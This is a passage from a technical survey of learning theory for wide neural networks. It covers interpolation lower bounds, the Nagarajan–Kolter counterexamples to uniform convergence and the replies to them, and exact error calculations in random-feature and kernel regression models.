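Zhou and colleagues compared smooth networks of width 64 to 512 with the kernel method on a quadratic polynomial target, with inputs from the unit sphere in five dimensions. Apart from a short initial phase, the gap between the two methods' predictions shrank as the width grew, and the wider networks' test errors were closer to that of the kernel method. The approximation holds at far smaller widths than the theorem requires, at least on a smooth, low-dimensional problem.

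### Training on to interpolation

An upper bound that grows with training time does not prove that the error grows too, but matching lower bounds exist for noisy labels in a fixed dimension.

In one dimension, the simplest case, *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a wide two-layer ReLU network reaches the optimal rate n^(−2/3) if training stops early. If the network instead trains on evenly spaced inputs until it fits every label, it becomes essentially linear between neighbouring inputs. When the labels have independent noise of variance σ², the noise in the prediction a fraction s of the way between two neighbouring inputs has variance ((1 − s)² + s²)σ², which averages ⅔σ² over the interval. More data shorten the intervals but leave this average unchanged, whereas n^(−2/3) falls to about 0.002 at n = 10,000.

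The same thing happens in higher fixed dimensions. A noisy label pulls an interpolating function away from f* in a neighbourhood whose volume is of order 1/n, and the n such neighbourhoods together fill a constant share of the space. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues prove this in *Mind the spikes* (2023) for the NTK of fully connected ReLU networks of any fixed depth, with inputs on part of a sphere. Their result does not require exact interpolation. If the training error stays below the noise variance by a fixed fraction, the excess loss does not tend to zero, whatever the training time or the strength of the norm penalty.

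The argument requires that the function is not much rougher than the interpolating function of smallest norm, a condition that kernel gradient descent always satisfies. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) extends the lower bound to every interpolating function whose norm is within a constant factor of the smallest, for a wide family of norms that measure the size of derivatives. An algorithm that finds some other smooth interpolating function therefore does no better. A much rougher function can avoid the bound by fitting each noisy label with a spike so narrow that it hardly affects predictions at new inputs. Haas and colleagues produce such spikes by adding small high-frequency oscillations to the activation function. In their experiments, a two-layer network with ReLU plus a high-frequency sine wave interpolated noisy two-dimensional data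 and still predicted well.

When the excess loss does tend to zero despite interpolation of noisy labels, researchers speak of benign overfitting. They call overfitting tempered if the excess loss settles at a positive constant. The clearest positive result for deep lazy networks concerns classification. *Benign Overfitting in Deep Neural Networks under Lazy Training* assumes that the inputs form two well-separated clusters, one for each class, and that each label flips with probability p. It also assumes that the NTK between two inputs is larger on average by some C > 0 when they belong to the same class. A step on a correctly labelled example then raises the correct output at a typical new input, and a step on a flipped example lowers it. After n steps the correct output has grown in proportion to ηn(1 − 2p)C. With 10% of the labels flipped, that is still 80% of the growth with clean labels.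 The error rate on new data is at most

p + exp(−c·(ηn(1 − 2p)C/Lip)²),

where c is a constant and Lip is the largest rate at which the network's output changes with its input. Since the labels of new data also flip with probability p, no classifier can have an error rate below p.

This theorem covers a case that the margin theorems exclude, but its bound applies only to the network after n steps of SGD, one per example. A separate argument shows that training can make the training loss arbitrarily small. The kernel assumption holds roughly for MNIST, where the average two-layer NTK value was usually larger within a digit than between digits in a sample of 1,000 images per digit. In the paper's example, with inputs spread uniformly inside a sphere, C shrinks as 1/√d.

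For regression, the same paper proves an upper bound on the excess loss. When n and d grow in proportion, this bound tends to a constant set by the label noise and the random initialisation. The bound is compatible with tempered overfitting, so it does not show that the excess loss vanishes, which the word "benign" suggests.

Lai and colleagues offer another explanation for networks that seem to overfit without harm. A classifier reaches 100% training accuracy once every output is closest to the right label, usually well before the training loss is near zero, so training that ends at that point has in effect stopped early. They find that this effect depends on the strength of the signal in the data. Their account fits experiments on clean labels, but a network with 100% accuracy on flipped labels must have fitted at least part of the noise.

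### Bounds that are uniform over inputs

In the kernel literature, "uniform generalization bound" can also mean a bound that holds at every test input at once. *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues, 2021) bounds |f*(x) − f̂(x)| in this sense, for the single function f̂ that the method learns. Unlike uniform convergence, such a bound does not cover the other networks that training might have produced.

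Their result concerns the infinite-width limit, where f̂ solves kernel regression with a norm penalty. The inputs are chosen one at a time rather than sampled at random. Each new input is the point where the kernel model is currently most uncertain, which spreads the inputs almost evenly over the sphere. If f* has a finite norm in the NTK's function space (β = ½), the largest error for a ReLU network is of order n^(−1/(2d)), up to logarithms. The proof bounds this error by √(effective dimension / n), again up to logarithms.

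Controlling the error at every input gives a larger bound than controlling its average. In three dimensions with n = 10,000, the largest error is about 0.2, or 0.05 when squared, while the optimal rate for the mean squared error is n^(−0.6), about 0.004. Smoother activations reduce the largest error, to about 0.06 with the square of the ReLU. Vakili and colleagues found decay rates consistent with the theory on synthetic targets in two to four dimensions, with up to 8,192 examples.

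### What the target has to satisfy

In all these theorems, the assumptions about the target are defined by the network's own kernel. The condition α = 1 adds no restriction, so the assumption that matters is that the source condition holds with a useful β and a moderate B. With α = 1 and β = 0.05, the rate is n^(−1/11), and an excess loss of 0.01 takes about 10²² examples. This rate is still optimal in the theorem's sense, because no method does better on the worst target in such a large class.

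Some simple targets don't satisfy the condition for any β. Cubic targets are an example when the kernel comes from Arora and colleagues' network, because that kernel lacks odd powers above the first. On the unit circle, the target cos³θ equals (3 cos θ + cos 3θ)/4, and the eigenvalue for cos 3θ is zero. In the lazy limit the network never learns this component, which makes up 10% of the target's mean square, however many examples it is trained on. Vakili and colleagues note that adding bias terms gives the kernel the missing powers.

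Nitanda and Suzuki tested how much the match between target and kernel matters. They built targets from leading eigenfunctions of the kernel for the output layer, the input layer or both, and trained one layer or both. Training the matching layer, or both layers, reduced the test error faster than training only the non-matching layer.

If the network's predictions are close to the kernel method's, its error cannot be much larger or much smaller than the kernel method's. Widening the network until the theorem applies therefore also removes any advantage it might have had over the kernel, including on targets that kernels learn badly.

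## Counterexamples where uniform convergence fails

A uniform-convergence bound gets smaller when the set of functions gets smaller. The proofs in earlier sections use balls around the initialisation, which contain many networks that training would never produce. Excluding those networks can tighten the bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2019 that this is not always enough to make it useful. They constructed data on which gradient descent learns an almost perfect classifier, but uniform convergence over only the classifiers that gradient descent learns still gives a bound close to 1.

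### The tightest algorithm-dependent bound

A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ may fail on training sets of total probability up to δ. Let Ω be a collection of typical training sets with total probability at least 1 − δ, and let f_S be the model that the algorithm produces from S when random choices such as the initial weights are fixed. A reachable-set bound must cover f_S for every S in Ω, so the smallest set of functions it can use is {f_S : S ∈ Ω}.

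Nagarajan and Kolter define the tightest algorithm-dependent uniform-convergence bound as the smallest ε for which some such Ω satisfies

|R(f_S) − R_S′(f_S)| ≤ ε for all S and S′ in Ω,

where R_S′ is the average loss on the sample S′. Every two-sided uniform-convergence bound for the same algorithm and distribution is at least this large, however cleverly its proof describes the training run.

The definition evaluates f_S on every typical sample S′, not only on S. If S′ is drawn independently of S, the error of f_S on S′ is usually close to its test error. The counterexample therefore uses a sample S′ that depends on S.

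### A linear classifier that memorises noise

In the simplest example, each input x has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, with D much larger than n. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part of x is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part ξ is a Gaussian vector with variance 32/D in each coordinate, so its squared length is close to 32.

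The classifier f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ starts from w = 0 and takes a gradient step of size 1 to increase yᵢf(xᵢ) for each training example. The gradient does not depend on w, so the order and grouping of the examples make no difference, and the result is always

w = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

The signal part of w is 2nu, and its noise part is Σᵢ yᵢξᵢ. The classifier is right on an example when the output margin, y·f(x), is positive. The signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4n·(1/n) = 4 to the margin on every example. The inner product of the noise of two different training examples has mean zero and variance D·(32/D)² = 1,024/D, so all n training examples together contribute a random term with variance of about 1,024n/D. For n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, its standard deviation is about 1.

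| Example | From the signal | From the example's own noise | From the other examples' noise | Output margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the training set | 4 | 32 | 0 ± 1 | about 36 |
| new | 4 | – | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| in the training set, with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | 0 ± 1 | about −28 |

The classifier gets every training example right, and it gets a new example wrong only when the random term falls four standard deviations below its mean, which happens about 4 times in 100,000. But if we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the signal and the label unchanged, the classifier gets all 1,000 examples wrong.

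### Why no collection of typical samples avoids the problem

Let S′ be the noise-reversed copy of S. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is as likely a sample as S. The model trained on S′ is also as accurate as f_S. We cannot dismiss S′ as atypical, because if Ω contained only one member of each pair (S, S′), its probability would be at most one half.

The argument can fail for a random S in four ways. S may lie outside Ω, S′ may lie outside Ω, and the population error of f_S may exceed ε, each with probability at most δ. The bound for S′ is the same as for S because they have the same distribution. The fourth possibility, that f_S classifies some example in S′ correctly, has probability at most 2δ/3. For δ = 0.05 these probabilities add up to at most about 0.18, so most training sets avoid all four failures. For any such S, the population error is at most ε and the error on S′ is 1, which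 makes the tightest bound at least 1 − ε. The theorem holds for δ below ¼ when D is at least a constant multiple of both n·log(n/δ) and n·log(1/ε). Its proof uses a conservative lower estimate of 8 for the noise term instead of 32, and 8 is still twice the signal.

Every classifier in this smallest set is accurate, so a better description of training could not fix the failure by removing poor models. Each classifier does badly on only a tiny share of samples, but these samples differ from one classifier to the next. Uniform convergence allows only a single exceptional collection of samples, of probability δ, for all classifiers together.

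Nagarajan and Kolter extend the argument to bounds that depend on the trained model, such as a multiple of ‖w‖/√n, and show that these are also at least 1 − ε for most training sets. The usual way to get from a Rademacher complexity to an error rate is to count training examples with small output margins as partly wrong. This does not help either, because for any margin threshold, the resulting guarantee cannot stay below one half with the required confidence.

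This is consistent with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary and sufficient for learning in binary classification. In that theorem, a class is learnable if one method succeeds on every data distribution. Gradient descent in the example succeeds on one simple distribution, and with n examples it would fail on more complicated ones.

### The bounds for lazy networks on the same data

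A lazy network is close to a linear model on fixed features, with weights that start from zero displacement, so the bounds from earlier sections have direct counterparts here. The learned w has squared length 36n, with 4n from the signal and 32n from the noise, so its length is 6√n, or about 190 for n = 1,000. The inputs have length √32 ≈ 5.7. The norm-ball calculation gives a Rademacher complexity of 6√n · 5.7/√n ≈ 34. Dividing this by the output margin of 36 on the training set gives 0.94, and doubling that, as in the standard theorem, gives a bound of about 1.9.

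The bound stays at 1.9 as D/n grows, because the number of examples, n, cancels and D never appears. The true error depends only on D/n. It is about 11% at D/n = 100 and about 0.004% at D/n = 1,000, and it tends to zero as the ratio grows. Nagarajan and Kolter also found that the distance from initialisation grows with n in networks trained on real images, which a later section covers.

The label complexity behaves in the same way. The matrix of inner products between training inputs is close to 32 times the identity, plus a small term from the signal that raises the eigenvalue along the label vector y to 36. The label complexity is therefore about n/36, compared with about n/32 for random labels. The bound is nearly the same in both cases, at 1.9 for the true labels, which the classifier can predict almost perfectly, and 2.0 for random labels.

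These calculations do not contradict the theorems on lazy training, which guarantee a small gap only when the label complexity is small compared with n, or when the margin γ stays fixed as n grows. Neither condition holds here. The best unit-length classifier for the whole distribution uses only the signal and separates the classes by 2/√n. After rescaling the inputs to length 1, the margin is γ ≈ 0.35/√n. For two-layer networks, uniform convergence, online-to-batch conversion and stability all give the rate 1/(γ²n), which is about 8 here for every n. All of these theorems hold for the example, but their bounds are vacuous.

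Online-to-batch conversion gives a better bound if it uses the recorded running loss instead of a margin. After k examples of a single pass, the signal contributes 4k/n to the next output margin, and the random term has variance 1,024k/D. Averaged over the pass, the error rate is about 32n/D, or 3.2% for the numbers above, mostly from mistakes near the start. With δ = 0.05, the martingale term adds 0.077, so the average error of the networks produced during training is at most about 0.11. For the same data, the tightest uniform-convergence bound, which is two-sided and holds over a fixed set of networks, is above 0.999 and so gives no useful information.

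The example is artificial in that, with D fixed, the error grows with n, because more training examples put more noise into w. Its inventors acknowledge this and suggest spreading the signal over K coordinates, so that the classifier must estimate the boundary from data. This adds an error of order √(K/n), and the total error falls with n when D is large enough.

### Neural networks with the same weakness

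Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether ordinary training has the same effect. They drew inputs in 1,000 dimensions from two spheres centred at the origin, with radius 1 for one class and 1.1 for the other. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons by SGD with batches of 64, until it classified 99% of the training examples with an output margin of at least 10. As the training set size n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as 1/√n.

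The bad data set moves each training input straight onto the other sphere and gives it that sphere's label. The inputs are uniform on each sphere, so the new set has the same distribution as a fresh sample. The network misclassified all of it, even with about 60,000 points, although training did not optimise for these errors. A moved point lies 0.1 from its training input, whereas two independent inputs are typically about 1.5 apart. In two-dimensional slices, the decision boundary bulged around the training inputs far enough to reach the other sphere, but it usually ran between the spheres around random test inputs.

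This experiment replaces a step of the proof with a measurement, and the result depends on the setting. When the outer sphere has radius 2, the trained network makes no errors on the test set or the bad set, so the lower bound does not apply. The lower bound also requires the network to be wide enough, or the inputs high-dimensional enough, for the number of examples. Nagarajan and Kolter argue informally that the boundary may keep its small bulges even at radius 2, and that a bound that must hold for a whole family of distributions would still fail.

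They also prove the result for a network of infinite width with exponential activations, in which training changes only the output weights. This model is exactly linear in its trained weights, so it is lazy in the strictest sense. Each input has D signal coordinates yu, with ‖u‖² = D/4, and D standard normal noise coordinates. A gradient step on the training example (xᵢ, yᵢ) adds

yᵢ · exp(‖(x + xᵢ)/2‖²)

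to the output at x. The exponent is about 0.75D if x is a new input from the same class as xᵢ and 0.5D if it comes from the other class, so the terms with the right label dominate and the network predicts well.

The bad data set reverses the signal and the label of each training input and keeps its noise. At each point in this set, the term from the original training input has an exponent of about D and the wrong label. It outweighs the terms with the right label, whose exponents are about 0.75D, so the network misclassifies the whole set. D only has to grow in proportion to log n, so the failure does not require more noise dimensions than training examples.

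From these cases, Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture, but do not prove, that SGD on overparameterised deep networks finds decision boundaries that are simple at a large scale but have many small fluctuations around the training data. The large-scale simplicity would make the networks accurate, and the fluctuations would make uniform convergence fail.

### Two-sided and one-sided bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter state two limits of their theorem. First, it covers only training without explicit regularisation, so uniform convergence might still work with weight decay, for instance. Second, it covers only two-sided bounds, which control |R(f) − Rₙ(f)|. They defend the second restriction by arguing that existing techniques bound both directions. PAC-Bayes bounds are a partial exception in form, because researchers usually state them as one-sided. These bounds compare a distribution over networks around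 the trained one with a distribution fixed in advance. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that a standard conversion of PAC-Bayes bounds to a single network still gives a bound of at least about 0.22 in the linear example.

The restriction matters because the classifier f_S has a small population error and a large error on S′, so the absolute gap is large even though the classifier is good. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, point out that a guarantee of accuracy requires only that bad models rarely fit the training data. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, add that the construction cannot exclude one-sided bounds in any setting. If the algorithm is accurate on typical data, then every model in the smallest set has a small population loss, so the largest value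 of R(f) − Rₙ(f) over the set is also small. However, this reasoning derives uniform convergence from the accuracy that uniform convergence should explain.

A one-sided bound therefore needs a set that we can describe without already knowing that its members are accurate. In the linear example, a norm ball does not give a useful bound. Reversing the signal part of the learned w leaves its length at 6√n, so the new classifier is in the same ball. Its output margin is 32 − 4 = 28 on every training example and about −4 on new ones, so it fits the training set perfectly but gets almost every new example wrong. Any valid bound over the ball, one-sided or not, is therefore close to 1.

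Adding the training margins to the description narrowly excludes this classifier. Scaling the noise part of w by 36/32 gives a classifier that uses no signal but still has a margin of 36 on every training example. Its error on new data is one half, and it is only 6% longer than the learned w. A proof based on lengths and margins would have to be accurate to within a few per cent to separate the two, while standard Rademacher arguments are loose by a factor of two or more.

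Some observers concluded that uniform convergence had failed entirely as an approach. Zhou et al. quote Mikhail Belkin, a prominent researcher on interpolation, as saying in 2019 that there was "no reason" why uniform bounds tight enough to explain interpolation should exist. Commentary in 2026 still takes this view, partly because later one-sided bounds have had little practical success. The mathematical results support a narrower conclusion, and two of the replies show that part of the approach still works.

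### Bounding a simpler surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a different model. For any surrogate g, the gap of the trained model f splits into three parts:

R(f) − Rₙ(f) = [R(f) − R(g)] + [R(g) − Rₙ(g)] + [Rₙ(g) − Rₙ(f)].

Only the middle part needs uniform convergence, so g should come from a small class. A g that depends less closely on the training data will usually fit them less well, and the last part measures how much worse the fit is.

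In the linear example of Nagarajan and Kolter, a natural surrogate keeps the signal part of w and sets the noise part to zero. It makes no errors on training or new data. The noise part rarely changes a prediction on new data because it is nearly orthogonal to a fresh input. Uniform convergence thus explains the signal part of the classifier, and this separate orthogonality argument explains why the noise part is harmless. Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered the same truncated classifier and objected that a bound on it does not fully explain the accuracy of the original one.

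Negrea and colleagues give a cleaner example. The inputs are random strings of 2d bits, and the label indicates whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learning rule predicts the correct label except on strings outside the training set that can be made by flipping every bit of a training string. Its population error is at most n/2²ᵈ, which is negligible, but it misclassifies almost all of the flipped training strings, so two-sided uniform convergence fails.

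Their surrogate is the average prediction after redrawing the first k bits of every training string at random and retraining. Averaging leaves the expected population error unchanged. The surrogate's error on the opposite strings falls to about 2⁻ᵏ, because a redrawn string rarely matches the original in all k bits. For strings of 100 bits and n = 10,000, the bound is vacuous without redrawing, but their theorem bounds the expected gap by 0.14 for k = 20 and by about 0.0001 for k = 30.

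If the surrogate g does not depend on the training data or equals f itself, the decomposition only restates the original problem. For linear regression with noisy labels, Negrea and colleagues choose the least-norm interpolator of the noiseless labels. Uniform convergence then controls the surrogate, but its training loss does not vanish, and bounding the effect of the noise still requires an earlier theorem by Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler. After correcting an error in the conditions, Negrea and colleagues obtained essentially the same risk bound as that theorem by reorganising its proof.

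### Restricting the set to interpolators

Zhou and colleagues keep the original predictor and shrink the set in a way that depends on the sample. Their example is linear regression with a fixed number of useful features of variance 1 and a very large number of junk features, which have total variance λ and no relation to the label. The labels have noise of variance σ². The least-norm interpolator uses the junk features to absorb the noise, and its predictions match those of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the squared weights) on the useful features. If λ/n tends to zero, the population loss tends to σ², the best possible value. (The squared loss here has no factor ½.)

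Uniform convergence over a norm ball fails in this setting because the largest gap in the ball is of the order of σ²√(n/λ), which tends to infinity. This is the product of the squared length of the interpolator, which grows as σ²n/λ, and the error in the estimated covariance of the features, which is about √(λ/n). The tightest algorithm-dependent bound is finite but still too large. Reversing the sign of the junk features leaves the distribution unchanged, as reversing the noise did for the classifier. If there are no useful features, the interpolator trained on the reversed data predicts −yᵢ at every original training input. Its errors there are 2yᵢ, so its loss on the original sample is 4σ². Its population loss is σ², so the two-sided bound is at least 3σ². A proof that the interpolator is optimal would need a bound of σ². The same lower bound holds for many interpolators besides the least-norm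 one, including the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

The reversed interpolator does not fit the original sample, so Zhou et al. take the supremum only over functions in the ball with zero training loss. The set now depends on the sample, but the statement is still uniform in that every short weight vector that fits the data has a small population loss. Learning theory has used statements of this form since Leslie Valiant's work in the 1980s. This version succeeds in the junk-feature example, where the worst interpolator whose length is within a factor a of the minimum has a population loss that tends to a²σ². The result requires both a small norm and a perfect fit.

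The result depends on exact constants. The fast-rate inequality of Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari, which the 1/n bounds for lazy networks use, has the right form, but its published constant is 200,000·log³n, and the constant must be 1 for this argument to work. The larger factor does not affect a rate of convergence, but it makes the bound useless when the population loss should tend to σ² rather than zero.

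### Bounds computed from the trained model

The proof for interpolators uses the distribution of the junk features. Bartlett and Long show that, for least-norm linear regression, no bound computed only from the trained model f, the sample size n and the confidence level δ can be reliably tight. Their result covers any function ε(f, n, δ) that bounds the excess loss for a broad class of distributions and grows by at most a constant factor when n grows by at most a factor of two. For every such bound, they find distributions on which the excess loss falls at least as fast as 1/√n, but the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least one half for most values of n.

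The proof compares two situations that produce the same trained model. In the benign one, the inputs come from a continuous Gaussian distribution in very many dimensions. Interpolating noisy labels does little harm there, because a new input is nearly orthogonal to the noise-fitting part of the weights. In the harmful one, all inputs are sampled from a pool of 2n inputs drawn beforehand. After about 1.39n samples, n distinct inputs have appeared, and about 35% of the pool has appeared exactly once. On a test input from that 35%, the interpolator repeats a single noisy label, which adds σ² to its loss, so its overall excess loss is at least about 0.35σ².

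Merging repeated inputs and averaging their labels does not change the least-norm interpolator. The merged sample from the pool has the same distribution as a sample of fresh inputs, except that averaging slightly reduces the label noise, which the benign distribution reproduces. The trained models and any bound computed from them therefore have the same distribution in both cases. The bound must be at least a constant to be valid for the pool, so it is far too large in the benign case. The condition on growth with n is needed because the two samples differ in size, 1.39n against n.

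The result also applies to one-sided bounds, because it concerns guarantees of good accuracy. It covers label complexity, which for a linear model is the squared length of the least-norm interpolator. Bartlett and Long note that the bound of Cao and Gu, like the label-complexity bound, does not fall to zero when the labels are noisy. Their theorem holds for any method of proof, so better proofs of the same kind of bound would not help for linear regression. The theorem does not cover bounds that use facts about the distribution, such as the optimal rates for kernel regression.

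### Limits on bounds that know the algorithm

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, ask when a bound that uses a complete description of the training algorithm can be close to the true error for every distribution. They call a class of functions estimable if some function of the trained model and the training set predicts the population error to within ε with high probability, whatever the algorithm and whichever function in the class generates the labels. If the class has VC dimension V and the training set has at most V/2 examples, ε cannot be much below 1/8. This failure affects at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution in their construction.

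Tight bounds are possible for some fixed algorithms. For example, if an algorithm always returns the same function, its training error is an excellent estimate of its population error, but it learns nothing. Gastpar and colleagues prove a general form of this trade-off. For sufficiently rich classes, an algorithm that learns a suitable part of the class well cannot have a tight bound for every distribution in the whole class.

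Parity functions show why an estimate of population error can fail even when it takes the algorithm into account. A parity function indicates whether the number of 1s in some fixed subset of the input bits is odd, and two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. With fewer examples than bits, many parity functions fit the same training set. Suppose an algorithm is biased towards a certain set of parity functions and outputs one that fits the data. If that function generated the labels, the population error is 0, but if another fitting parity function generated them, the error is ½. The algorithm, the training set and the trained model are identical in both cases, so any estimate is wrong by at least ¼ in one of them. The paper proves that ¼ is the limit on accuracy for parity functions. For the corresponding linear functions with 11 possible labels, two different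 functions disagree on 10/11 of the inputs, and the limit rises to 0.45.

Gastpar and colleagues present their theorem as stronger than the earlier counterexamples, which concern linear models and change the distribution with the sample size. In Nagarajan and Kolter's classification example, the signal shrinks as 1/√n. The theorem covers every kind of algorithm-dependent bound and keeps one distribution for all sample sizes. But it also sets a stricter requirement, that a bound be tight on all distributions in a setting where no algorithm could learn every function in the class. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that scholars disagree about which published bounds fall under their results.

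The bounds for lazy networks are consistent with this limit because they are small only for targets of low label complexity. With enough examples, few functions of small norm can fit the training set by accident, so the ambiguity in the parity example does not arise. Gastpar and colleagues recommend bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and distribution, since their theorems do not rule out such bounds. The optimal rates for wide networks trained with early stopping are of this type, because they hold for gradient descent on distributions that satisfy stated conditions.

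## Exact error calculations in random-feature models

The counterexamples in the last section use distributions built to make uniform convergence fail, and most show only that a bound must exceed some constant. In a simple enough model, one can calculate both the trained predictor's error and the largest error in a set of predictors, and compare them. The usual model is a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random initial values.

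### Frozen features and the minimum-norm interpolator

A random-feature model with m neurons computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(θⱼᵀx/√d), with j running from 1 to m,

where the vectors θⱼ are random and fixed, and training changes only the output weights aⱼ. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, describe a linearised network in the same way, as linear regression on the random features ∇f(x; θ₀). The gradient with respect to an output weight is simply that neuron's output. The random-feature model is therefore the output-layer part of a linearised network, and it is exactly linear in its trained weights at any width. It leaves out the first layer's gradients, so its kernel differs from the full NTK.

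When m exceeds n, many weight vectors usually fit the training data exactly. Gradient descent on the squared loss, started from zero, picks the shortest, just as it picks the solution closest to θ₀ in a linearised network. The reason is that every step adds a multiple of the training examples' feature vectors φ(xᵢ), so the final weights â are a combination of them. If b is another interpolating vector, then b − â has zero inner product with every φ(xᵢ), because both vectors give the same outputs on the training set. Hence b − â is perpendicular to â, and

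‖b‖² = ‖â‖² + ‖b − â‖².

For example, take a single training example with features (1, 2) and label 5. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the weights (1, 2), which have length 2.24. The weights (5, 0) also fit the example, but their length is 5. Ridge regression converges to the same minimum-norm interpolator as its penalty goes to zero.

Extra features let the weights spread out. If we duplicate both features in the example, the solution becomes (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1), and its squared length falls from 5 to 2.5. The number of features times the squared length is 10 in both cases, so this product is the natural way to compare norms across widths.

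### The supremum and the actual error

Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, carried out the comparison for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere of radius √d. The labels are a linear function of the input, with or without independent noise of variance σ². With R and Rₙ denoting the population and training loss (here without the factor ½), they calculated three quantities:

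- The norm-ball supremum is the largest value of R(a) − Rₙ(a) over all weight vectors with (m/d)‖a‖² ≤ A.
- The interpolator supremum is the largest R(a) over the vectors in the same ball that have zero training loss, the restriction that Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro proposed.
- The actual error is R(â), the population loss of the minimum-norm interpolator.

The suprema bound the error of â only if the ball contains â, so A must be at least (m/d)‖â‖². Yang and colleagues set A to 1.5 times this value in their plots. The actual error is then at most the interpolator supremum, which is at most the norm-ball supremum. These suprema are exact, so no proof of uniform convergence over the same set could give a smaller bound. Uniform convergence over a smaller set than the norm ball still could, so the norm-ball supremum is not the tightest algorithm-dependent bound in Nagarajan and Kolter's sense.

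Each supremum is the maximum of a quadratic function under a quadratic constraint. A Lagrange multiplier moves the constraint into the function, and the maximum then depends on the determinant of a random matrix with n + m rows. As n, m and d grow in fixed proportion, the logarithm of this determinant, divided by d, converges to a value with an explicit formula. The theorem assumes a linear target, a twice-differentiable activation and two technical properties of the random matrices that Yang and colleagues expect to hold but do not prove. Their plots use the ReLU, which is not twice differentiable at zero and so is not covered by the theorem.

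In simulations of a ReLU model with 500 features, 300 samples, dimension 200 and noise-free labels, the two suprema, averaged over 20 runs, lay close to their predicted curves. The limiting formulas therefore already describe a model of this modest size well.

### What more data does to each quantity

Here r is the ratio n/d, not the radius of earlier sections. The table shows how the quantities change with r when the number of features is very large. With label noise, the entries refer to the excess over σ², the smallest possible loss.

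| Quantity | No label noise | Effect of 100 times more data | Label noise, excess over σ² | Effect of 100 times more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-ball supremum | r^(−1/2) | 10 times smaller | r^(1/2) | 10 times larger |
| Interpolator supremum | r^(−1) | 100 times smaller | constant | no change |
| Actual error | r^(−2) | 10,000 times smaller | r^(−1) | 100 times smaller |

Yang and colleagues estimate these exponents by evaluating the exact formulas numerically and fitting straight lines on logarithmic axes. The fits involve no sampling noise, but they do not prove the exponents.

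Without noise, all three quantities tend to zero, so uniform convergence explains why the model generalises, but it greatly overstates how much data the model needs. Ignoring constants, the actual error reaches 0.0001 at r = 100, the interpolator supremum at r = 10,000, and the norm-ball supremum at r = 100 million.

With noisy labels, the norm-ball supremum becomes useless because the weights must grow to fit the noise. The scaled squared norm of the interpolator stays bounded as r grows when the labels are clean, but grows in proportion to r when they are noisy. Yang and colleagues found numerically that the supremum over a ball of scaled squared radius A behaves like A/√r, so with noisy labels it grows like r/√r = r^(1/2). It depends on the squared norm because the slope of the squared loss grows with the size of the predictions. Classical Rademacher bounds depend on A and r in the same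 way, so their weakness in this model comes from the worst predictor in the ball, not from loose inequalities in the proof.

The 1/r rate of the supremum over interpolators also limits the fast rates that uniform convergence can prove for lazy networks. For a ball of constant norm and zero training loss, the inequality of Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari gives a bound of order 1/n at fixed d, up to logarithms. This bound already matches the exact supremum over interpolators, so sharper inequalities over that set could not reach the true rate of 1/n².

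The constant in the noisy case depends on the choice of 1.5. A ball 50% larger than necessary leaves room for interpolators with larger error than â, and this room grows with r. If A is exactly (m/d)‖â‖², the interpolator supremum equals the actual error, but only because â is then the only interpolator in the ball.

Both suprema correctly reflect the effect of width. With r fixed at 1.5 and a noise variance of 0.1, all three quantities approach their limits at the rate d/m, so doubling the number of features halves the remaining distance to each limit, whereas a bound based on counting weights would get worse as features are added.

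### A formula for the average error of kernel regression

With infinitely many features, the random-feature model becomes kernel regression, for which a general formula predicts the average test error. It needs the eigenvalues μᵢ of the kernel, the coefficients cᵢ of the target along the eigenfunctions, the noise variance σ² and the strength δ of the ridge penalty (zero for interpolation). Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived it with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, found a simpler derivation and a more readable form. One first solves

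Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = n

for κ, a threshold on the eigenvalues (unrelated to the laziness criterion κ). The fraction Lᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ) is the learnability of eigenfunction i, close to 1 if μᵢ is far above κ and close to 0 if it is far below. The average squared error on new noisy labels is then

E = E₀ · (Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² cᵢ² + σ²), where E₀ = n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²).

The sum contains the part of the target that the model has not learned. The factor E₀, which is above 1, measures how much the model overfits. When δ = 0, κ is the value at which the effective dimension from the minimax theory equals n.

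In the random-feature model with a ReLU shifted to have mean zero, the kernel has d eigenvalues of 1/(4d), one for each linear function, and a long tail of tiny eigenvalues that add up to about 0.091. For a linear target of variance 1 without noise, the formula gives an error of 0.0016 at r = 10 and 0.00000013 at r = 1,000, a ratio of about 12,000, which is close to the 10,000 that the r^(−2) law predicts. With a noise variance of 0.1, the excess error falls from 0.012 to 0.0001 over the same range of r, in line with r^(−1). The tail makes this possible by absorbing the noise, as the junk features do in the linear-regression example of Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro.

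Other kernels have no such tail. If μᵢ = 1/i², then E₀ tends to 2 as n grows, so the excess error of interpolation tends to σ² rather than zero. This is the tempered overfitting that the lower bounds for fixed dimension describe.

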